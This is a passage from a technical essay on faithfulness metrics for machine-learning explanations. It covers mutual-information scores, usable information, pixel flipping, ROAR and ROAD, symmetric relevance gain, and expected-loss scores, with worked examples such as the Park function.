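If $Z$ is a copy of $X$, both counts are $k - 1$ for every record, barring ties, and the formula reduces to $\psi(N) - \psi(k)$. The score then depends only on the number of records $N$ and the choice of $k$, not on the handwriting. With $k = 3$, any thousand records would score about 6.0, and any million would score about 12.9. Kraskov and colleagues recommend a $k$ of 2 to 4, for which a score of 8.80 corresponds to between about 10,000 and 23,000 records. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez state neither $N$ nor $k$, so this explanation of the score is a guess, but it fits.

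The gap between Identity and Random looks no more meaningful. Random leaves seven continuous measurements untouched, so its true $I(X;Z)$ is also infinite, and the drop in score from 8.80 to 3.70 doesn't correspond to a drop in mutual information. Amjad and Geiger also consider the case where a dataset is treated as a finite list of records. The entropy of the input is then the logarithm of the number of records, and every extractor that keeps the records distinguishable gets the same score. Seven measurements would usually be enough to tell two records apart, so Identity and Random would score nearly the same.

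Only Entropy has a finite true value in the continuous case. That value is the entropy of $Z$, which one could again estimate by counting, this time over combinations of ranges. An entropy of 0.92 nats corresponds to about 2.5 equally likely combinations. But at least five of the ten features had three or more ranges each, and a single feature with three equally common ranges already has an entropy of 1.10 nats. So 0.92 is much too low unless nearly all the samples fell into the same few ranges.

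A likely cause is ties, meaning records with identical coordinates. Kraskov and colleagues assume continuous data and warn that ties will make any neighbour-counting program give wrong results. They recommend adding noise of about $10^{-10}$ to break them. Discretising produces ties by design, and so does overwriting values with −10. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez do not state whether they added the noise.

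Adding noise does not solve every estimation problem. *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables* (2014) proves that nearest-neighbour estimators need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the true mutual information. *Estimating Mutual Information by Local Gaussian Approximation* (2015) adds that these estimators tend to underestimate mutual information when the variables are strongly related. An extractor's features are usually strongly related to the input, since the extractor computes them from it.

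*The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) describes the usual way to avoid the infinities, which is to sort the values into bins before measuring. The results are finite but depend on the bin width, so two research groups could report different scores for the same extractor without either making a mistake.

### True labels, predictions and a perfect score for saying nothing

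Even with a perfect estimator, we would still have to choose $Y$. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez define it as "target values (e.g. class labels)", but in the Avila experiment they use the tree's predictions. The tree is wrong about 40 per cent of the time, so the two targets are very different. With the true labels, $I(Z;Y)$ would measure how well the features identify the real copyist, and features that the tree never uses could raise it. Since the purpose is to explain the tree, its predictions are the right choice.

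That choice has an awkward consequence, because the input completely determines the prediction. Kolchinsky and colleagues analyse this situation and find that the best possible compromise between the two scores is a plain copy of $Y$. For any weight $\beta$ from 0 to 1, $Z = Y$ maximises

$$I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(X;Z)$$

A feature extractor that turned each handwriting sample into the single feature "the tree predicts 7" would thus keep all the information about the prediction and as little as possible about everything else. An explanation using this feature would be that the tree predicted 7 because it predicted 7. Other points on the trade-off curve are no more interesting, since an extractor can reach them by outputting $Y$ some of the time and a constant otherwise. The winning extractor in the four-number example also copied the output, but it looked sensible because "at most 2" happens to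 be a readable description.

### Complete and unreadable

At the other extreme, an extractor can keep all the information without helping anyone, because mutual information does not change under any reversible recoding. In the four-number example, an extractor that swaps the names of 2 and 3 keeps all 2 bits about $X$ and the full bit about $Y$, but the condition "at most 2" becomes "1 or 3". With thousands of pixels instead of four numbers, a reversible recoding can leave nothing that a person would recognise.

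Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019), in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, showed this experimentally with images of handwritten digits. A linear classifier reached about 85 per cent accuracy using only the raw pixels of the top half of each image. They then trained a reversible network to recode those pixels to make linear classification as hard as possible. Accuracy fell below the raw-pixel level, although the recoding had destroyed no information. They also suggest a thought experiment in which the classifier receives the raw bits of images compressed losslessly as PNG files. The effect on explanations would be at least as bad, since people couldn't interpret an attribution to the four-hundredth bit of a PNG file.

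Amjad and Geiger want a representation to be informative about the target, discard other information, allow a simple decision rule and withstand small disturbances. The two mutual information terms address only the first two of these requirements. In one of their examples, two networks get identical scores even though one separates the classes so that a single threshold can tell them apart, while the other interleaves them.

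Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez have a reasonable reply to much of this, because they offer the metrics as a guide to selecting explanations for a user study, and nobody would choose PNG bits for people to read. When the candidates are all readable, such as three ways of dividing blood pressure into ranges, a low $I(Z;Y)$ is a useful sign that one of them has merged patients whom the model treats differently. With discretised features and the model's predictions as $Y$, one can also estimate both scores by counting, given enough data for the number of combinations, which avoids the infinities. This defence works only if a person has already screened the candidates for readability, and it limits the scores to checking for lost information.

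### Information that a given reader can use

A measure of information can take a reader's computational limits into account. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start with the example of intercepted encrypted messages. Such a message is nearly useless to anyone with limited computing power, but in Shannon's theory it holds as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text does, because an observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt it.

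They therefore fix a set $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the observer is allowed to use, and measure how much the features improve the best prediction within that set:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z), \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[z](y)\big]$$

Here $f[z](y)$ is the probability that predictor $f$ assigns to the true outcome $y$ given $z$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the same quantity for predictors that receive no input. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, the result is ordinary mutual information.

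In the four-number example, suppose the reader can only choose a cut-off and make one forecast below it and another above it. With the original numbers, a cut-off between 2 and 3 yields the full bit. After the swap, the outputs in order are yes, no, yes, no, and the best cut-off separates one number at the end from the other three. That yields only 0.31 bits, so usable information falls when the numbers become harder to read, even though mutual information stays the same. Swapping the names back would restore the full bit, so processing can increase usable information, which the data processing inequality rules out for mutual information. Xu and colleagues also prove that estimates of usable information from data become reliable with enough samples, provided that $\mathcal{V}$ is not too rich.

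Other researchers have used the measure for purposes besides explanation. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) uses it to estimate how hard a dataset is for a given family of models, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes it as an "observer-relative" version of Shannon's measure.

Scoring feature extractors by usable information would fix the scrambling problem but not the copying one, because a copy of the prediction is as usable as a feature can be. It also might not have exposed Random. When $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of linear predictors with a fixed Gaussian spread, usable information equals $R^2$ multiplied by the variance of $Y$, and $R^2$ was misleading in the Avila experiment, although LIME computes it around one sample rather than over a dataset.

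Someone also has to choose $\mathcal{V}$. Sokol and Flach observe that "high sugar content" is closer to how people think than "70g of sugar per 100g", and that the right representation often depends on the user and the application. A radiologist might warrant a larger $\mathcal{V}$ than a patient, so the formula can account for the audience, which mutual information can't. But $\mathcal{V}$ is a set of prediction models, and we would need an experiment with people to find out whether either person predicts as well as those models do.

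## Scoring attributions by hiding parts of the input

Mutual information can show that an extractor has discarded information, but not whether an attribution assigns the right importance to the remaining features. The usual way to check this is to hide features and measure how the model's output changes. If an attribution assigns the most importance for the label "wolf" to a patch of snow, covering that patch should lower the "wolf" score more than covering any other patch.

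Scores based on hiding parts of the input form the largest family of faithfulness metrics. They require no human labels, but the evaluator has to choose what replaces the hidden features, and that choice can change which explanation method scores highest.

### Pixel flipping

Pixel flipping is a loop, and *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) describes its main steps:

1. Rank the pixels from the highest attribution to the lowest.
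2. Replace the top pixel with zero or a random value.
3. Run the model and record its score for the class it first predicted.
4. Replace the next pixel as well, and carry on down the ranking.

In *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, Maeß, Montavon and colleagues (2025) define the metric as the area under the curve of recorded scores. A smaller area is better, because the score should drop sharply early on if the top pixels mattered. Region perturbation, which *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) describes as a generalisation, replaces whole regions instead of single pixels.

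Suppose a photograph has three patches and the model gives "wolf" a probability of 0.9. Hiding patch A lowers this by 0.4, hiding B by 0.3 and hiding C by 0.1, regardless of which other patches are hidden. If an attribution ranks the patches A, B, C, hiding them in that order produces the curve 0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, which averages 0.425. The reverse ranking produces 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.1, which averages 0.575. Over random rankings, the mean is 0.5.

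The score depends only on the order of the attributions. Attributions of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 get the same score as 100, 2 and 1, although the second set greatly exaggerates the importance of A.

The curve above is also called a deletion curve. An insertion curve starts from a fully hidden picture and reveals the most important patches first, so a good ranking makes it rise early and gives it a large area. In the example it runs 0.1, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and averages 0.575, the same average as hiding the least important patches first. If hidden patches are filled the same way, the insertion curve is that deletion curve read backwards, because revealing the two most important patches, for example, leaves the same picture as hiding the least important one.

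*Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) calls the two removal orders most influential first (MIF) and least influential first (LIF). A faithful attribution should have a low MIF area and a high LIF area.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Two scores from DeYoung and colleagues evaluate a set of selected words instead of a full ranking. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* restates them with the following notation. Let $s(x)$ be the probability the model assigns to its predicted class, $R$ the set of selected words, $x^{R}$ the text with only those words, and $x^{\setminus R}$ the text without them.

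$$\mathrm{COMP}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}), \qquad \mathrm{SUFF}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{R})$$

Comprehensiveness should be high, because deleting the words the model relied on should hurt the prediction. Sufficiency should be low, because those words alone should support the prediction. If $R$ holds the top $k$ words of an attribution, comprehensiveness measures the drop at one point on the deletion curve, and sufficiency measures the shortfall at one point on the insertion curve. Selecting the entire text makes sufficiency perfect and leaves no text to support the prediction when $R$ is deleted, so comparisons are fair only between selections of similar length.

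The two scores can contradict each other even for a simple model. Suppose the model is $f = x_1 \text{ OR } x_2$, both inputs are true, and the explanation selects only $x_1$. Keeping only $x_1$ leaves the output true, so sufficiency is 0, which is perfect. Deleting $x_1$ also leaves the output true, because $x_2$ is still true, so comprehensiveness is also 0, the worst possible score for this model. If the model is $x_1 \text{ AND } x_2$, the same explanation has perfect comprehensiveness and the worst possible sufficiency.

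A film review that calls the acting "superb" and the script "brilliant" may work like the OR model. An explanation that lists only "superb" gives a true, short reason for the positive label and scores well on sufficiency. To score well on comprehensiveness, the explanation should list both words, which someone would need to know to change the label. Neither score is wrong about the model, but someone who reads only one could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the explanation.

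### Infidelity

Infidelity, from Yeh and colleagues, also checks the sizes of the attributions. For an attribution $\phi$ and a random perturbation $I$, it compares the change that the attribution predicts with the change that actually occurs:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Lower infidelity is better. In this form, the formula treats attributions as slopes. For $f = x_1 + x_2$ at the input $(1, 3)$, the slopes are $(1, 1)$. They predict every change exactly, so their infidelity is 0. The contributions $(1, 3)$ add up to the output of 4 but score much worse. If the perturbation sets $x_2$ to zero, they predict a drop of $3 \times 3 = 9$, while the real drop is 3, which gives a squared error of 36.

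Yet the contributions are correct in their own units, and dividing each one by its feature's value recovers the slopes. The mismatch of units is enough to produce a bad score here. Wang and Wang (2022) argue in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* that a metric can fairly judge an explanation only if the two have compatible goals.

The infidelity score also depends on the choice of perturbations. Very small ones favour the gradient, because it is the local slope. If every perturbation moves the input to the same baseline, any slopes that add up to the total change in output get a perfect score. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez note that different attribution methods optimise infidelity under different distributions of $I$. They also object that the metric requires baselines, which they consider unnecessary in general. But their own monotonicity score also requires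 a choice, because it averages over a distribution of values for each feature.

### The value of a missing feature

The same function shows how much the baseline matters. Its output at $(1, 3)$ is 4, and the table shows how that output changes when a baseline value replaces one feature.

| Hidden feature | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (−1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 4 falls to 3 | 4 falls to 2 |
| $x_2$ | 4 falls to 1 | 4 stays at 4 |

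$x_2$ matters three times as much as $x_1$ when the baseline is zero, but only $x_1$ matters when the baseline is $(-1, 3)$. An attribution that ranks $x_2$ first therefore gets the best possible pixel-flipping score under the first baseline and the worst possible score under the second, even though the model and the attribution are the same.

The function $f$ doesn't determine which baseline to use, because the right one depends on the comparison we want to explain. Zero is right for explaining why the output is 4 instead of 0, and $(-1, 3)$ is right for explaining why it is 4 instead of 2. If the inputs are a patient's test results and $(-1, 3)$ is the average patient, a doctor would probably want to hear about $x_1$, since the other result is ordinary.

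### Inputs the model has never seen

Hiding features can also make an input unlike anything in a neural network's training data, as when a grey square covers the snow in a photograph. If the score for "wolf" then falls, the cause may be the missing snow or the grey square itself.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The accuracy of a network trained on clean photographs dropped from 76.68 per cent to 0.5 per cent. A new network trained on photographs with the same kind of damage reached 63.53 per cent. So at most about 13 of the 76 points that the original network lost were due to missing information, and the rest were lost because the damaged photographs were unlike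 those it was trained on.

This can produce absurd rankings. Wang and Wang ran pixel flipping on a standard image network, VGG-16, and compared a random attribution with Grad-CAM, a gradient-based relative of class activation maps. The random attribution made the score fall faster, so it ranked higher. A likely reason is that flipping random pixels leaves small holes all over the picture, while flipping Grad-CAM's top pixels removes one compact region and leaves the rest intact.

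Blücher and colleagues point out that more realistic fillings have problems too, because a generative model that paints over part of a dog may add content from another class, such as a duck. Plain fillings can also push the model towards a class associated with the filling, such as "checkerboard".

How strange a filling is to a model also depends on how the model was trained, so a grey patch can work almost like missing information for one model and seriously disrupt another. Blücher and colleagues compared two networks with the same architecture, one of which was trained on heavily altered images. When average colours covered much of the picture, that network still recognised the correct class with confidence, while the other soon lost confidence.

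### Retraining on the damaged pictures

Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the model so that it adapts to the hidden pixels. Their benchmark, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), computes an attribution for every training and test image and replaces the 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of pixels it ranks highest with the mean colour. It then trains a new network from scratch on the modified training images and measures its accuracy on the modified test images. The further the accuracy falls, the better the attribution.

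They first checked the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of them informative. They used the worst possible ranking, which put those 4 last. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking had been good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 uninformative features were gone.

The real experiment covered 18 attribution methods on three image collections, with five networks for each setting, 1,350 in all. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that blocks negative signals) did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did much better. Both compute 15 attributions on noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squared attributions, while VarGrad takes their variance. Classic SmoothGrad, which averages the attributions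 without squaring them, did worse than a single attribution.

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez reply that a retrained model gives little insight into the original one. If the new model performs just as well without a feature, that may be because the feature is strongly correlated with another one. In their view, ROAR measures the interpretability of the data rather than of the model.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model uses only $x_1$, although $x_2$ is always an exact copy of it. A faithful attribution gives all the importance to $x_1$. When ROAR removes $x_1$ and retrains, the new model uses $x_2$ and loses no accuracy, so the faithful attribution looks useless. An attribution that wrongly ranks both copies at the top gets a better score.

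Hooker and colleagues expected redundant features to delay the fall in accuracy, so they measured several removal levels to catch the drop when the last copy is removed. This can reveal the redundancy, but it doesn't improve the score of a faithful attribution, which need not rank $x_2$ above any other feature the model ignores. The objection therefore seems right. *GANMEX* (2020) also describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of the dataset.

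This affects how to read other ROAR results. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that, for three methods including integrated gradients, accuracy on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset held up until 70 per cent of the pixels were removed. The three methods may have chosen unimportant pixels, or the remaining pixels may have carried much the same information as those removed.

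### Holes that give away the answer

A retrained network can also learn from the positions of the hidden pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) warned. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a task where the label is the side of the picture the object is on, left or right. Hiding the pixels that a good attribution ranks highest removes the object but leaves a hole where it was. The retrained network can infer the label from the hole's position, so its accuracy stays high and the good attribution gets a bad score.

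They split the outcome of such a test into three terms. If $C$ is the class, $M$ the mask that marks the hidden pixels, and $x'$ the picture after filling, then

$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the class information in the shape of the holes. The third subtracts the part of that shape information that cannot be recovered from the filled picture. If every hole has the same flat colour, a network can recover the mask exactly, so the third term is zero and the full second term remains.

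To see how much the masks reveal, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, with no pixel values. On CIFAR-10, it reached almost 80 per cent accuracy using masks from one attribution method, compared with 85 per cent for a network given the full images.

Their remedy is to replace each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, plus a little noise, so that the missing pixels are hard to detect. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones each have a weight of 1/12. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the program solves for all of them together.

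The two removal orders then agreed much better. Across eight attribution methods, the rank correlation between the most-relevant-first and least-relevant-first rankings rose from −0.01 to 0.61. Rankings with and without retraining also became similar, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining and called the result ROAD (RemOve And Debias). Scoring one method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 65 minutes with ROAR.

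ROAD also meets the objection from Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, because it tests the original model without retraining. The reason for the improved agreement is less certain. Rong and colleagues suggest that leaking masks caused much of the disagreement, but agreement also rose from 0.01 to 0.58 without retraining, when the network had no chance to learn what the holes meant. In that case, the new filling probably helped by making the pictures less strange. The eight methods were all variants of integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, so the agreement might not extend to very different methods.

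Another approach is to use images whose parts can be removed without leaving a hole. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduces a dataset of synthetic birds whose individual body parts researchers can remove. The drawback is that the results apply to networks that classify artificial birds, while most users want to explain a network that does something else.

### Blurring an attribution improves its score

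In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised for a workshop in 2026), Song, Cha and Seo tested whether ROAR rewards information about the model. They blurred attribution maps without using the model or the image, which, by the data processing inequality, cannot add information about the model.

Across three datasets, nine maps and three removal levels, a standard Gaussian blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. Spreading each local maximum over its surroundings improved the ROAR score in 74 and the ROAD score in 76. The size of the effect varied, and Grad-CAM gave inconclusive results under ROAR. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* had reported a similar effect earlier, when smoothing raised its own method's ROAR performance to the level of Grad-CAM's.

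This result alone is weaker than it looks, because blurring might bring a noisy attribution closer to the truth even though it adds no information. Removing noise from a photograph also adds no information, but it can make the photograph a more accurate picture of the scene.

Another of their experiments shows that this cannot be the full explanation. They compared two ways of removing random pixels from bird photographs without using the model. With half the pixels gone, the retrained network was 71 per cent accurate when the missing pixels were scattered and 28 per cent accurate when they formed one rectangle. A compact hole lowers accuracy more simply because the network cannot guess the contents from nearby pixels. Without retraining, Wang and Wang's random pixels had scored better than Grad-CAM's compact regions, so the shape that does better seems to depend on whether the network has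 been retrained.

Song and colleagues also prove with a small example that an attribution map can score better after losing all its information about the model. The data are two coin tosses, and the label is the first toss. The model relies on the first toss in half the cases and on the second in the other half, and the attribution correctly marks the toss it uses. When ROAR removes the second toss, the label is still visible in the first. If a processing step changes every attribution to mark the first toss, the attributions no longer contain any information about the model. But ROAR now removes the label every time, so the retrained model does no better than chance. The score improves because the first toss predicts the label, whichever toss the original model used.

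### Subtracting one removal order from the other

Blücher and colleagues kept the original model and looked for a score that depends less on the filling. They tested 40 versions of pixel flipping on 100 ImageNet photographs, varying the filling, the number of patches and the network. They got 17 different rankings of the attribution methods when they removed the most influential patches first, and 23 when they removed the least influential first.

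In a comparison of three methods, for example, integrated gradients came first under MIF and last under LIF when the filling came from random training images. These positions reversed when a generative model supplied the filling. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* shows that someone could manipulate an evaluation by changing innocent-looking settings until it gives the result they want. It proposes ranking methods across many settings as a defence.

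Blücher and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to the average area for a random order, which we can call $B$. If a filling destroys the prediction almost immediately, $B$ is close to 0, and even a perfect ranking can hardly make the MIF curve fall faster. If the prediction survives most of the removals, $B$ is close to 1, and the LIF curve has little room to do better. They therefore measure each order's gain over random and add the two gains, which they call the Symmetric Relevance Gain:

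$$\mathrm{SRG} = (B - \mathrm{MIF}) + (\mathrm{LIF} - B) = \mathrm{LIF} - \mathrm{MIF}$$

The random baseline cancels out. In the example with three patches, SRG is $0.575 - 0.425 = 0.15$ for the correct ranking, 0 on average for a random one and −0.15 for the reverse.

Across the 40 versions, SRG produced only 7 different rankings, and the remaining disagreements were between neighbouring, low-ranked methods. SRG scores also varied less. For layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network one layer at a time, the variance across versions was 0.0005 for SRG, compared with 0.0110 for the MIF gain and 0.0128 for the LIF gain.

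But SRG still depends on the baseline, as it did for $x_1 + x_2$. For an attribution that ranks $x_2$ first, a baseline of $(0, 0)$ gives average heights of 7/3 for LIF and 5/3 for MIF, so SRG is 2/3. With a baseline of $(-1, 3)$, the heights are 8/3 and 10/3, and SRG is −2/3. The subtraction corrects for how destructive a filling is overall, but not for the baseline's effect on which feature matters. The experiment on photographs suggests that this effect is mostly the same across common image fillings, but one cannot assume so for a patient's test results.

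The number of patches also predicted how far a ranking would differ from the most common one, at least as well as the choice of filling did. A pixel-flipping score for an explainability method therefore also reflects the units in which the test hides the picture, and the feature extractor determines these units.

### Explanations that resemble the test

In the final comparison by Blücher and colleagues, Shapley values came first with an SRG of 0.47. Layer-wise relevance propagation scored 0.35, the plain gradient 0.25 and integrated gradients 0.23. Computing Shapley values involves hiding patches and recording the output, as the test does, and here both used the same filling. With the worst-matching filling, the Shapley values' score fell to 0.40, which was still the best, so the match explains only part of their lead. If faithfulness means predicting what happens when patches disappear,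 their top rank is justified, but a user who cares about small changes to the pixels might still prefer the gradient.

*Towards Symbolic XAI* (2024) matches its explanations to the test even more closely, this time on text. It scores logical statements about words, such as "these words are absent" or "only these words are present", and uses the scores to decide which words to remove or add. It ran the flipping test on 170 texts from SST, a collection of sentences labelled by sentiment, and 97 film reviews. The paper attributes its good results to statements that cover both the presence and the absence of words. Those statements describe exactly the inputs that the test creates. These results therefore show that the method can predict the effect of removing words, but not that one list of word importances could do equally well at both removal and insertion.

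"Missing" is also harder to define for text. In one test, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez kept a news excerpt's important words and replaced the others with random words from the corpus, so "men accused of plotting a coup" became "men accused of plotting a laude". Deleting words avoids such nonsense, but it can change the meaning. The same excerpt says that the men plead "not guilty". Deleting "not" makes the text say that they plead guilty, so the change in the model's output measures the effect of reversing the plea rather than the effect of leaving it unknown.

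## Expected-loss scores for attributions and examples, with a worked function

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez score attributions by treating features as unknown instead of hiding them. Suppose all of a patient's test results are known except blood pressure. We can run the model on many plausible blood pressures and measure how far its outputs are from the output for the real reading. If the outputs barely differ, blood pressure mattered little for this patient.

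The premise is that a feature's importance should be proportional to this average error:

$$|a_i| \propto e_i = \int l\big(y^*, f_i(x_i)\big)\,p(x_i)\,dx_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the attribution to feature $i$, and $y^*$ is the model's output for the input $x^*$ being explained. The function $f_i$ is the model with every other feature fixed at its value in $x^*$, $p$ is the distribution of plausible values for feature $i$, and $l$ is a loss, such as squared error. The average $e_i$ is the expected loss. Since $y^*$ is the model's output, computing $e_i$ doesn't require the true label.

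"Proportional" is too strong if taken literally. For $f = x_1 + 2x_2$, with both features uniform between 0 and 1, the expected squared errors at $x_1 = x_2 = 0.5$ are 1/12 and 1/3. Strict proportionality would make the second feature four times as important as the first, although its slope is only twice as large. This matters little in practice, because the scores don't measure proportionality.

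The premise replaces the choice of a baseline with the choice of $p$. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez allow the unknown feature to vary either independently of the others ("true to the model") or as it does in the data when the others are known ("true to the data"). The second option has much the same problem that they find in ROAR. If a model uses only $x_1$, and $x_2$ is always an exact copy of it, then $x_1$ can be inferred from $x_2$, so the expected loss is zero and the only feature the model uses counts as unimportant.

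### Four scores for one attribution

Monotonicity is Spearman's rank correlation between the absolute attributions $|a_i|$ and the expected losses $e_i$. It is 1 if both rank the features in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.

Non-sensitivity counts the features for which exactly one of the attribution and the expected loss is zero. A lower count is better. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of explanation metrics, describes this as a check for both false positives and false negatives. A plain gradient can fail the check. In the one-variable network that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero, but the expected squared error is 1/6 when $x$ is drawn uniformly from between 0 and 2.

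Complexity is the number of non-zero attributions.

Effective complexity is the smallest $k$ for which fixing the $k$ features with the largest attributions, and letting the others vary, keeps the expected loss below a tolerance $\epsilon$. A low value means a person can ignore most features without being far wrong about the output. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez consider such an explanation both simple and broad because it still holds when the unimportant features change.

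Effective complexity was added because the other three scores consider one feature at a time. In the model $x_1 \text{ OR } x_2$ with both inputs true, $x_2$ keeps the output true even if $x_1$ is unknown, so the expected loss for $x_1$ is zero, and the same goes for $x_2$. A perfect non-sensitivity score then requires zero importance for both features, so the Shapley attribution, which gives each one half, gets the worst possible count of 2. Its effective complexity is 1, which is more sensible because knowing either feature is enough to know the output.

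### The Park function by hand

To test the scores, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez use a function from a 1992 thesis by Jeong Soo Park:

$$f(x) = \tfrac{2}{3}e^{x_0+x_1} - x_3\sin x_2 + x_2$$

The function takes six numbers between 0 and 1 but ignores $x_4$ and $x_5$. For the input $(0.24, 0.48, 0.56, 0.99, 0.68, 0.86)$, the output is 1.404.

The paper does not name the loss for this test, so the figures below assume squared error and uniformly distributed features. The calculation for $x_3$ is the shortest. With the other features fixed, only the term $-x_3 \sin 0.56$, or $-0.531\,x_3$, can change. Replacing 0.99 with a random value $u$ gives an error of $0.531\,(0.99 - u)$, and the average squared error is $0.282 \times 0.323 = 0.091$.

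| | $x_0$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$, $x_5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 0.513 | 0.181 | 0.002 | 0.091 | 0 |
| Gradient | 1.37 | 1.37 | 0.16 | −0.53 | 0 |
| Input times gradient | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.09 | −0.53 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.30 | −0.27 | 0 |

The gradient is the same for $x_0$ and $x_1$, but the expected loss for $x_0$ is almost three times as large. This is partly because $x_0 = 0.24$ is further from the middle of the range than $x_1 = 0.48$, so a random replacement for $x_0$ usually raises the output a lot. The expected loss therefore depends on both how unusual a feature's value is and how steeply the function rises.

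Monotonicity is the correlation between the features' ranks by expected loss and their ranks by attribution. Ranks run from 1 (smallest) to 6, and the two unused features share rank 1.5. The expected losses have ranks 6, 5, 3, 4, 1.5 and 1.5, and the integrated gradients have ranks 3, 6, 5, 4, 1.5 and 1.5. Once we subtract the mean rank of 3.5 from each rank, the feature-by-feature products of the two lists add up to 10, and the squares in each list add up to 17, so the correlation is $10/17 = 0.59$. For input times gradient it is $14/17 = 0.82$. The plain gradient has a tie between $x_0$ and $x_1$, which lowers its sum of squares to 16.5, and its correlation is $16.5/\sqrt{17 \times 16.5} = 0.99$.

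All three match the published scores. Absolute error would rank the expected losses in the same order, so that order does not depend on having guessed the right loss.

For effective complexity, the gradient ranks $x_0$, $x_1$ and $x_3$ highest. Fixing those three leaves an expected loss of 0.0024, while fixing only $x_0$ and $x_1$ leaves 0.106. Input times gradient has the same top three in a different order. Integrated gradients rank $x_0$ fourth, and leaving it unknown gives an expected loss of 0.513. Any tolerance between 0.0024 and 0.106 therefore gives the published values of 3 for the first two methods and 4 for integrated gradients. A tolerance of 0.2 would give the gradient a value of 2, and a tolerance of 0.001 would give every method a value of 4.

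All three methods have a complexity of 4 and a non-sensitivity of 0. Random attributions, which Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez included as a check, do worse on every metric, with a monotonicity of 0.12, a complexity and effective complexity of 6, and a non-sensitivity of 2.

The unused features inflate the monotonicity scores. For integrated gradients, $x_4$ and $x_5$ contribute 8 of the 10 in the numerator. Over the four features the function uses, the correlations are 0.95 for the gradient, 0.40 for input times gradient and −0.40 for integrated gradients. Adding more unused inputs to the function would push all three scores towards 1 without improving the explanations of the other features. Six features are also very few for a rank correlation, so a random ranking would reach 0.59 or more about one time in ten.

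### Integrated gradients and the zero baseline

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez conclude that integrated gradients are less faithful here because they assign less importance to $x_0$ than to $x_2$ or $x_3$. They argue that $x_2$ hardly matters when $x_3$ is 0.99, since $x_2 - 0.99\sin x_2$ is roughly $0.01\,x_2$. That approximation is poor near the top of the range of $x_2$, where the expression reaches 0.167 instead of 0.01. But 0.167 is still small compared with the 1.85 by which varying $x_0$ moves the output, so they are right that someone who doesn't know $x_2$ loses very little.

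It is less clear that integrated gradients is wrong. The four attributions add up to $1.404 - 0.667 = 0.737$, the change in output from the zero baseline, as completeness requires. Along the path from zero to the input, $x_3$ rises from 0 to 0.99. While $x_3$ is small, raising $x_2$ raises the output almost one for one, but by the end of the path $x_2$ has almost no effect. So $x_2$ contributes to the change in output from zero, but it hardly matters once $x_3$ is known to be 0.99. Integrated gradients gets a lower monotonicity score because it measures the contribution to that change, while monotonicity measures how much $x_2$ matters when $x_3$ is already known.

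Moving the baseline to the middle of the range, with every feature at 0.5, makes the two comparisons more alike. The attributions to $x_0$, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ become −0.41, −0.03, 0.02 and −0.25, which again add up to the correct difference, −0.67. The monotonicity rises from 0.59 to 0.94, and the effective complexity falls from 4 to 3. Integrated gradients now beat input times gradient, although neither the function nor the formula has changed. The published score therefore reflects the choice of a zero baseline. Even when a metric uses no baseline itself, its scores still depend on the baselines used by the methods it evaluates.

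### Changing the units of one feature

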